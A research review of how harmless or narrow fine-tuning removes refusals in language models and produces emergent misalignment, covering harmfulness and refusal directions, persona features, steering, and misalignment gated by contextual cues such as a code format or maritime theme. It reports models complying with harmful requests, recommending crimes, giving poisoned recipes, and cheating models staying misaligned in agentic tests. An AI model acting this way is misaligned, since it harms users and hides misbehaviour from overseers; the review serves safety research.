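Chat models put each message into a template, which adds a few formatting tokens after the user's request. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's activity at the last token of the request with its activity at the last token of the template. The comparison was informative when the model made a mistake, either answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request still resembled its activity on other harmful requests, but by the end of the template it resembled its activity on requests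 that the model accepts.

Zhao and colleagues subtracted a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, which gave a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Adding either direction to the activity on a harmless request could make the model refuse. To distinguish their effects, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

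The result for the refusal direction is hard to interpret, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. In reply to a reader of their online post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers suggest that this direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words. But the harmfulness direction can't simply have been promoting refusals, because it made the model reply "Certainly".

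The angle between the two directions depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. Models from five families had a similar structure. A change in the late layers could therefore affect refusal without affecting recognition.

Models also seem to learn to recognise harm before they learn to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) took the refusal direction from four chat models and looked for it in the pretrained models they were built from. Along this direction, harmful and harmless instructions produced much the same pattern in the pretrained models as in the chat models. The pretrained models had received no safety training, so the pattern presumably reflected recognition of harm more than a decision to refuse.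 In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the finished assistant's behaviour, and directions from later stages of training had a much larger effect.

Safety training therefore appears to strengthen a representation that already exists and connect it to refusal.

### What changes inside the model

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct still recognizes harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. They measured its activity on harmful requests along two directions, one for harmfulness and one for compliance, which they calculated by comparing answers that comply with answers that refuse. Fine-tuning changed activity along the harmfulness direction only slightly, but it considerably increased activity along the compliance direction from the middle layers onwards. Harmful and harmless requests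 also remained clearly separate in a two-dimensional plot of the model's activity.

The refusal direction can shift during fine-tuning. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on reasoning problems and general dialogue, recalculating the direction during training. It moved most during the first pass through the data, and shifted considerably in the deeper layers of every model. When the researchers penalized changes in activity along the original direction, the models' safety declined less. This makes it more likely that the drift contributes to the loss of refusals and isn't just a side effect, although a strong penalty also made the models worse at the new task.

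In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) make a more direct case for overwriting. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and tracked a small group of directions that together produce refusals. Harmful requests activated the original directions less as training went on. When they recalculated the directions from the fine-tuned model, the new group had also rotated away from the original. They conclude that fine-tuning displaces the structure behind refusal rather than merely leaving it unused. However, harmful examples train the model against refusing much more directly than harmless ones do. The directions that produce refusals are also difficult to identify in a model that has mostly stopped refusing.

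A fine-tuned model may still recognize harmful requests but represent harmfulness differently. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples, after which the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in one test. New probes of the models' late layers still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time. But in a further test of five models, the harmfulness direction had turned by an average of 54° from its original position. The cosine of 54° is about 0.59, so a later step that still read the old direction would receive only about 59% of a signal along the new one. A model could therefore contain all the information it needs to recognize harm, but in a form its refusal mechanism no longer detects properly. Fine-tuning on harmless data may turn the direction less.

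### Does the failure happen in the last layers?

Guo and colleagues argue that safety training connects harmful requests to refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless data breaks this connection near the model's output but leaves the model able to recognise harmful requests. They support this with three analyses of the effects of fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

The first uses a technique called the logit lens, which treats the activity at an intermediate layer as if it came from the last one and converts it into a score for each possible next token. At the start of the answer to a harmful request, Guo and colleagues calculated

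refusal margin = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

Before the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers, making the margin positive. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive.

This suggests that the refusal signal is still present but the tendency to comply is stronger. However, Guo and colleagues report these scores only for harmful requests. If the refusal score rose in the same way for harmless ones, the rise would be weak evidence that the model had recognized harm.

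In the second analysis, Guo and colleagues used activation patching, copying activity at the position where the answer begins between the models from before and after the harmless fine-tuning. Copying the earlier model's last-layer activity into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the difference in refusal margin. Copying in the other direction made the earlier model's margin negative. They conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

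This doesn't follow, because activity so close to the output already contains the decision, wherever in the model fine-tuning changed it.

Patching earlier layers had a smaller effect, which grew with depth, perhaps because the fine-tuned model's early layers still supply what refusal needs. But Guo and colleagues patched only one position, and Zhao and colleagues found that recognition of harm is clearest a few tokens earlier, at the end of the request. Later layers could still use the receiving model's own activity there, so early patches would have little effect no matter where fine-tuning had done its damage. Patching every position at a middle layer would be a much better test.

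The refusal margin is also an imperfect measure of refusal. For 32 requests, one of Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a probability above 90% of opening its answer with a refusal, but it still produced harmful content for 22 of them.

### The curvature measure

The third analysis measures how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. Suppose we move the weights a small distance α in some direction. The harm to refusal behaviour is then approximately

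½λα²

where λ is the curvature in that direction. A high curvature means that a small change does a lot of damage. Guo and colleagues estimated the highest curvature in each part of the model, using harmful requests paired with refusals. After 100 harmless examples, it had risen 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's output matrices. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the same measure for correct science answers rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that harmless fine-tuning makes the late part of the refusal route fragile and has much less effect on ordinary knowledge.

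But the rise in curvature may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The estimate depends on the squared gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which grows as the refusal becomes less likely. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to its score is 1 − p. If p falls from 90% to 67%, the gradient rises from 0.10 to 0.33 and its square rises about elevenfold. Science answers remained fairly probable, so their gradients would have grown less. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the curvature for refusals continued to fall in the middle layers. The late layers seem to have changed differently, but the size of the increase isn't good evidence that they caused the failure.

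Guo and colleagues also found that the curvature for refusals is concentrated in fewer directions than the curvature for science answers, and they take this to mean that refusal depends on a narrow pathway. The wording of refusals may account for some of this concentration. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing helpful answers with refusals to the same harmless requests raised a measure of gradient concentration from 0.29 to 0.57, so the refusal text must have caused the increase. Some concentration specific to harmful requests remained after the researchers controlled for the effect of refusal text.

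### The loss of general knowledge

Fine-tuning on harmless data also reduced the Llama models' general knowledge, which suggests that it did more than break the mechanism that leads to refusal. The released Llama model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost 31% of its score above chance. After 5,000 examples, it had lost 93%.

The timing suggests that refusal and general ability decline through separate processes. Llama's harmful-answer rate reached 75% after 100 examples and was slightly lower after 5,000, while most of its loss on MMLU came between those two points. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' grammar models stopped using deleted rules long before their representations decayed.

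Qwen is a clearer example of refusal failing before general knowledge. Fine-tuning the version with 256 added safety examples on 100 harmless examples raised its harmful-answer rate from 0% to 72.4%, but lowered its MMLU score by only three points. The corresponding Llama version is an even clearer example when fine-tuned with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, its harmful-answer rate was 58.8%, but its MMLU score had fallen only from 66.5% to 64.5%. Refusal can evidently fail without much other damage, even after fairly long training.

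The wider damage may be less complete than it looks from the MMLU scores. On ARC-Easy, a school science test that also mostly has four options per question, the released Llama model's score fell from 82% to 55%, so the model kept about half of its score above chance. The full fine-tuning in these experiments was also quite harsh, with a learning rate 2.5 times the one Guo and colleagues used for safety training.

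The logit-lens and patching results come from a model fine-tuned on 100 examples, so they don't show whether recognition of harm survives fine-tuning on 5,000. Something useful for refusal probably does survive, since 50 safety examples were enough to bring refusals back.

### Conflicting gradients

A rival explanation is that some harmless examples happen to push the weights in directions that damage refusal, overwriting the parameters that support it. If g is the gradient of the loss on a harmless example, r the gradient of the loss on refusals and η the learning rate, a training step changes the loss on refusals by about

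−η(g·r)

When g and r point in roughly opposite directions, g·r is negative and refusals become less probable. Earlier studies found that a small set of outlying examples with strongly conflicting gradients could cause much of this drop in refusals. If those examples were the only cause, removing them should protect the model.

Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that ranked lowest for conflict, using two ranking methods from earlier work. These are the harmful-answer rates:

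| Safety examples added | 100 random examples | Lowest conflict, first method | Lowest conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, but in all six, more than half of harmful requests still got an answer. Conflict therefore affects how severe the failure is, but refusal can fail without outlying examples.

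The experiment doesn't rule out a more general conflict. Nearly every answer in Alpaca does what the user asked, so even the lowest-ranked examples may conflict slightly with refusal, and the effects of a hundred of them could add up. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance to this cumulative effect of the whole dataset. Their explanation is also compatible with a routing failure, since conflicting gradients could change the weights in a way that breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

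### Which of the four cases is it?

Early in fine-tuning, refusal failure looks most like global suppression. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but mostly answers both. The link between recognizing harm and refusing may be intact but too weak to override the tendency to comply, or fine-tuning may have partly overwritten it, as the drift of the refusal direction suggests. After much longer fine-tuning, the model also loses general knowledge, which makes wider overwriting plausible.

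The high rates do not rule out compartmentalization. Guo and colleagues found a similar loss of safety on two other benchmarks, but they did not systematically vary the form of the requests. Alpaca consists of plain instructions, and so do many harmful test requests. If fine-tuning suppressed refusal only for plain instructions, it would produce the same results as suppressing it everywhere. Testing harmful requests late in a long conversation, or in another format far from the training data, would help distinguish the two.

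### Is refusal a fair stand-in for values?

A model can be harmless without refusing. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models that complied with harmful requests, using only the output of harmfulness probes that they kept updating. The models became much less harmful but rarely refused, so counting refusals would have missed most of the improvement. One model responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

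Refusals are also unusually formulaic. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same few words, whereas the most common opening for ordinary requests began about 1% of answers. They then trained models to respond to harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. The models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The researchers argue that models learn such refusals much like any other arbitrary string, so the refusals are easy to learn and to lose.

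If the formula were the main problem, answers that explain what is wrong with each particular request should last much longer. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested this by training models on one kind of answer or the other, then continuing with harmless data. The harmful-answer rate here is the share of answers that a judge scored as at least moderately harmful:

| Safety dataset | Fixed refusals, before and after harmless data | Tailored answers, before and after harmless data |
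|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 49% to 75% | 29% to 59% |
| SorryBench | 24% to 87% | 11% to 70% |
| BeaverTails | 42% to 80% | 35% to 61% |

Models with tailored answers always ended up safer, but mostly because they started out safer. Their increase in harmfulness after fine-tuning was clearly smaller only with BeaverTails, and it was slightly larger with Do Not Answer. So formulaic wording explains at most part of the fragility.

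Refusal is probably among the easiest values to remove, because models learn it late, from limited training, and express it in stock phrases. But the tailored answers were neither formulaic nor arbitrary, and fine-tuning on harmless data still undid much of their effect. Other values that a model learns only in a short final stage of training may be just as easy to lose.

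## Does training on bad behaviour replace the assistant's character?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, but training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can seem to change its whole character. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other assistants to answer coding requests with insecure code. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

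The insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. When the requests said the code was for a security course, training on nearly identical answers produced little broad misalignment. This suggests that the misaligned models had learned less about code than about what sort of assistant would give a user insecure code without a warning.

One popular explanation is that the bad training switches the model from a helpful persona (a consistent character it can adopt) to an evil one. This assumes that the evil persona existed before the bad training and that the helpful one still exists afterwards, and each claim needs its own evidence. The view that fine-tuning adds conditional behaviour on top of the model's values depends on the second claim, but most of the evidence concerns the first.

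### How to find a persona inside a model

The simplest way to find a persona direction v is to subtract one average from another, as Zhao and colleagues did to find the harmfulness and refusal directions. Here, one average comes from a model's answers when it is prompted to be evil, and the other from its answers when it is prompted to be harmless.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose the trait in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activity h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

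h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant and each d is a direction. For any given token, almost all of the strengths a are zero, so each direction tends to capture something fairly specific. Researchers call these directions features and interpret them by reading the texts on which they are most active.

Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of it to the activity while the model writes its answer:

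h′ = h + αv

If a positive α makes an ordinary model misbehave, the direction is sufficient to cause the behaviour. If a negative α makes a misaligned model behave better, the misbehaviour depended at least partly on that direction. A very large α turns any model's answers into nonsense, so researchers limit the share of incoherent answers. They also need to compare the direction's effect with the effect of random directions.

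Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and recorded which features became more active on 44 test questions. They steered with the 1,000 features that had increased most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

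Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with a single feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. About a fifth of the features they had picked as plausible causes produced misalignment. In three of the models, those features reached average rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. Whether steering causes misalignment therefore depends on which feature is used.

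### Did the bad persona exist beforehand?

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad persona makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning. But the same persona affects answers on other subjects, so the model becomes more broadly misaligned.

Their autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, which fits this explanation. However, they selected the toxic persona feature by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf avoided this by extracting the directions before any misaligned training. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, generated an answer under a neutral prompt, then processed that answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference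 in activity came from how the model represented the speaker.

Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and sports, and kept the four strongest directions from each. The sets overlapped substantially, with a score of 0.51 where random directions would give 0.0008. Nadaf combined them into one small group of directions, then removed them from the model's activity or added them to it:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers with persona directions | Misaligned answers with random directions |
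|---|---|---|
| None, after fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% | – |
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed only when the fine-tuned model answers | Reduced by 36% | Almost unchanged |
| Added to the model without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% | None |

The zero in the second row is weak evidence, because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was trained on, so it had no bad advice to generalize from. The comparison with random directions may also be uneven, since there were as many of them as persona directions but they may have carried less of the model's activity.

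The last row doesn't have the first problem. The model had never been fine-tuned on bad data, so it must already have been able to act this way. This is not very surprising, since a suitable prompt can also make a model play a villain. It matters more whether bad training uses the same directions. Removing them after training has a partial effect, which suggests that it does.

Nadaf's own training runs on insecure code are a further reason for caution. Models trained on this code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found therefore did not appear at this scale.

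Nadaf also started from a finished assistant, so the directions could have come from its later training rather than pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published versions from many points in pretraining. They described a character called Alex and had these versions continue the story, instead of instructing them to be evil. They could extract directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy after only 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from these early versions could steer the finished assistant, although the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining.

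Moskvoretskii and colleagues show that a model can form a usable evil persona long before it becomes an assistant, and that alignment training need not destroy it. Preference training made steering OLMo-3 towards evil less effective but didn't prevent it, so in this case the older trait that survived was the bad one. The researchers did not train the model on bad data, so they can't show that emergent misalignment uses these persona directions.

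### One evil persona or several?

A single evil persona is probably too simple an explanation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's activity. After training on bad behaviour, models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

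They then compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models prompted to be evil. The correlation averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But the prompted models varied widely. The correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where it was about the same as after fine-tuning.

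We would also expect this pattern if fine-tuning activated an evil persona more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. In the gate formula, the persona would be the added behaviour, and g(x) would fall as prompts became less similar to that data. So the result counts against a persona that is fully active on every prompt, but not against one whose influence depends on the prompt.

Their comparison of misalignment directions is a stronger objection. In Olmo, the directions from models trained on bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were nearly at right angles. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

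This doesn't necessarily contradict Nadaf's finding that the persona directions for code overlapped with those for other subjects. Those directions came from describing a speaker as reckless, not from a model trained on insecure code. The three misaligned models Nadaf compared had all been trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions among such models.

Models trained on different bad data also describe themselves differently. According to *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice behave harmfully and identify as misaligned AI systems. Other misaligned models behave harmfully without identifying that way. Different datasets therefore seem to activate a family of related bad personas to different degrees, rather than a single one.

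### Has alignment eroded?

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, attributes the same behaviour to erosion of earlier alignment. On this view, training on insecure code weakens what the model learned when it was trained to be an assistant, so the model moves back towards its pretrained behaviour.

Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code. The assistant gave a low probability to an answer expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans. The other two gave it much higher probabilities, which were similar to each other. Giordani then drew a line from the pretrained model's average activity to the assistant's, and measured where the model trained on insecure code lay along it. In the early layers that model was close to the assistant, but in the deeper layers it moved towards the pretrained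 model.

This is weaker evidence that the model moved back towards its pretrained state than it sounds. Suppose the line runs from the pretrained model at 0 to the assistant at 1. A misaligned model at 0.6 could have moved 40% of the way back, but it could also have moved a long way in some other direction, which this measurement would miss. The activity was also measured on examples of insecure code, which the misaligned model had just learned to write, so it may not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary conversation.

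Giordani's other evidence is that insecure code and the same code with an educational purpose produced opposing gradients. But Giordani subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them. If that average covered both datasets, subtracting it would tend to make the two groups point in opposing directions even if they were originally similar. Nadaf measured whether the first training step made misaligned answers more probable relative to aligned ones, and found that both datasets had an effect in the same direction, with insecure code's only about 7% larger. After adjusting for gradient size, harmless chat had a slightly larger effect than either, so much of the early movement is unrelated to bad intent.

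Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation for the misalignment. But the model had still been trained to be a helpful assistant, and the fine-tuning could have eroded that training.

The two accounts are largely compatible, since fine-tuning could both strengthen a bad persona from pretraining and weaken the assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that bad training made GPT-4o's toxic persona feature more active and its features related to explanations and sensible advice less active. Suppressing most of these helpful features in the original model caused little misalignment, while strengthening the toxic persona caused a lot.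 Weakening the assistant is therefore probably not enough on its own to produce the full effect.

### Damage to the model's ability to play characters

Training on bad behaviour may also damage a model's ability to keep personas distinct. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models from four families to answer a questionnaire about moral attitudes while playing 100 different characters. They tested three versions of each model: the original, one fine-tuned on secure code and one fine-tuned on insecure code.

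The models trained on insecure code gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role. A measure of this consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

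Costa and Vicente also measured how many directions Qwen3-235B uses to distinguish 1,000 characters. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each direction, the effective number of directions is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio (PR) is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variation, and about 1.06 when one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. After training on insecure code, the PR at the last layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage point.

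Shifting every character in an evil direction would not alone change the PR, so the result suggests that something else happened too. But the result comes from one training run per dataset, and the effect is small in most of the network. Training settings may also matter. Two Qwen models trained on other harmful datasets, with a learning rate 20 times lower, showed much smaller increases in the spread between the characters' average answers.

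Costa and Vicente acknowledge that this kind of damage can occur alongside a shift to a darker persona, so their results don't contradict the evidence that bad personas existed before fine-tuning. The results cast more doubt on the claim that the helpful persona survives, because if a model's characters become less distinct, the assistant may not remain intact.

### How many features are new?

A crosscoder is an extension of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models at once. It combines their activity into one list of feature strengths z, then reconstructs each model's activity using a separate set of directions:

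original activity ≈ D_old·z

fine-tuned activity ≈ D_new·z

Each feature therefore has one direction in the original model and another in the fine-tuned one. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, classify features by the angle between these directions and by their relative length:

ρ = length in fine-tuned model / (length in original model + length in fine-tuned model)

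A feature appears to be new if ρ is near 1 and lost if ρ is near 0. If ρ is near 0.5, the feature is shared when the angle is small and redirected when it is large. Sinha and colleagues used this classification to study preference training, not misaligned models. The changes varied with both the training method and the model. In the Llama and Qwen models, DPO mainly rotated shared features, while another method, ORPO, weakened activity related to preferences.

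Crosscoders can make old features look new. They use only a few features at a time, and some versions enforce this by penalising feature strength. The penalty can shrink a shared feature's direction in one model almost to zero, or lead the crosscoder to represent one concept with separate features for the two models.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) that narrow fine-tuning changes so little of a model's activity that a standard crosscoder uses its limited features to represent what the original and fine-tuned models have in common. Their version also learns to predict the difference between the two models. In models with emergent misalignment, it found a toxic persona feature and another related to apologies and refusals.

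A count of new and shared features would therefore be hard to interpret, especially since researchers partly fix the proportions in advance. Kassem and colleagues reserved 80% of their features for differences between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserved 5% for features exclusive to one model in a comparison of Llama and Qwen, and Sinha and colleagues required 6% to be shared. Steering the original model with an apparently new feature is a better test. If this produces the bad behaviour, the original model could already use that direction, whatever the feature's ρ.

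### Does the good persona still exist?

The most direct evidence that the helpful persona survives comes from experiments that restored it. OpenAI found that one feature had lost more activity than any other in its misaligned models. It is most active on instructional web text and, in conversations, on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. Strengthening this feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent.

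The added direction contains no advice about health or law, so the model must still have been able to produce good answers. But the feature comes from an autoencoder trained on the pretrained version of GPT-4o, so strengthening it may bring back a style of sensible explanation that the model learned from the web rather than the values it learned as an assistant. Steering the pretrained model with the same feature would help distinguish these possibilities.

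Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that a few attention heads account for much of the bad behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three kinds of bad advice and replaced the outputs of five of its 576 heads with those of the original model. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

| Training data | No replacement | Five selected heads | Five random heads |
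|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

All the other heads kept their fine-tuned weights, so most of the fine-tuned network could still help produce good answers. But the replacement outputs came from the original model, so they may have supplied what the fine-tuned model had lost. The experiment also used only nine prompts.

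Removing bad directions avoids this problem. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned, about a third of its misalignment disappeared, so at least some of its good behaviour was still available. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment to about 1% by subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2. But subtraction can push a model past neutral towards the opposite of the feature, so this larger reduction is harder to interpret.

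These tests mainly measure whether a model stops giving malicious answers. A model could pass them with a bland, harmless persona and still have lost much of what its developers taught it about honesty or when to refuse. Testing those values separately after steering would show how much of the original assistant's character remained.

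## When does the new behaviour stay confined to certain contexts?

On the compartmentalized account, a model trained on bad behaviour should still behave well wherever the context doesn't resemble the training data. Emergent misalignment looks like a counterexample, because the bad behaviour spreads far beyond the training data. But developers rarely train a model only on bad examples, and when it trains on good ones too, its bad behaviour often survives only on prompts that share features with the bad ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports several ways of producing this pattern, and its experiments are the best behavioural evidence that fine-tuning can add behaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

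### Good data can hide bad behaviour

The experiments use eight open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with 100 answers to each.

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. One in five was a fish recipe with a poisonous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and it did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But it gave some misaligned answers to questions with a maritime theme, such as how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rates on three of these questions were 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%. Each rate is based on at most 100 answers, only a handful of them misaligned, so the experiment shows that the effect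 exists but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

A second experiment gives much stronger evidence. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) telling them to write their answers as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in this format and less than 0.4% of the time without it. The instruction itself is not malicious, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under it.

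The proportion of insecure code made little difference. When it was 90% of the training data, GPT-4o's rate of bad behaviour was 25.0% with the code format and still below 0.4% without it. After training on insecure code alone, the rate without the format had been about 20%, so replacing a tenth of the data with good conversations was apparently enough to keep the bad behaviour out of ordinary chat.

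In the third experiment, the researchers trained on the good data after the bad, as a developer might on discovering the problem. After 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the code format, about ten times the rate without it. This remaining effect is small, roughly ten bad answers out of 2,400 across the three models tested, compared with one without the format. The good conversations didn't use the code format, yet they removed most of the bad behaviour there too. If the format strictly gated the bad behaviour, training without the format would not have reduced it.

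Much more misalignment can remain when the tests differ more from the good data. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) of models that had learned to cheat on tasks during training similar to Anthropic's own. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment. Nobody had designed a cue in this case, so gates don't seem to be an artefact of unusual datasets, such as those about fish.

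### Why a model learns a gate

Suppose a fifth of the training examples show bad behaviour, and the prompt always reveals which ones. A model that ignores the prompt can do no better than give bad behaviour a probability of 20% everywhere. Its average loss per example is then

−0.2·log₂ 0.2 − 0.8·log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits

When the training data mixes good and bad examples, a model that uses the prompt to tell them apart can reduce the loss to zero, so training favours any feature that separates them. If every example is bad, a model that always behaves badly also reaches zero loss, so distinguishing between prompts doesn't reduce the loss any further.

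The model may tie the new behaviour to a different feature of the training examples than the developer intended. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice mixed with generic good examples. The bad examples differed from the good ones in both the situation the user described and the advice the user wanted, so the model could use either to tell them apart. Ideally, it would give bad advice only when a user asked for advice on the relevant subject. But adding a single sentence about the user's situation before unrelated questions raised the rate of misaligned answers from 1.9% to 18.9% for the security model and from 5.6% to 58.2% for the medical one.

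They then repeated half of the good examples with an extra sentence about the user's situation in each copy, keeping the good answers and the total amount of data the same. These are the rates of misaligned answers to questions with a cue:

| Good examples in the mix | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic examples only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half repeated unchanged | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
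| Half repeated with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half repeated with a sentence from the bad training data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The last row shows that the cue works mainly because it never appears with a good answer in training. The extra sentences confined the bad advice to fewer contexts but did not remove it, since the models still gave it at least 92% of the time when asked for advice in the field itself. Sentences from everyday chat also helped a lot, perhaps because they taught the model to base its answer on the request and not on what comes before it.

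Fine-tuning can make misalignment depend on context even without good examples in the training data. The security model trained without any gave misaligned answers to 36.0% of ordinary questions and 63.4% of questions with a cue. Mai and Kaczér warn that the second figure is inflated because they excluded incoherent answers, which were common on cued questions. Still, bad data alone seems to cause some misalignment in every context and more when the cue is present, and adding good data then suppresses it on prompts like the good examples.

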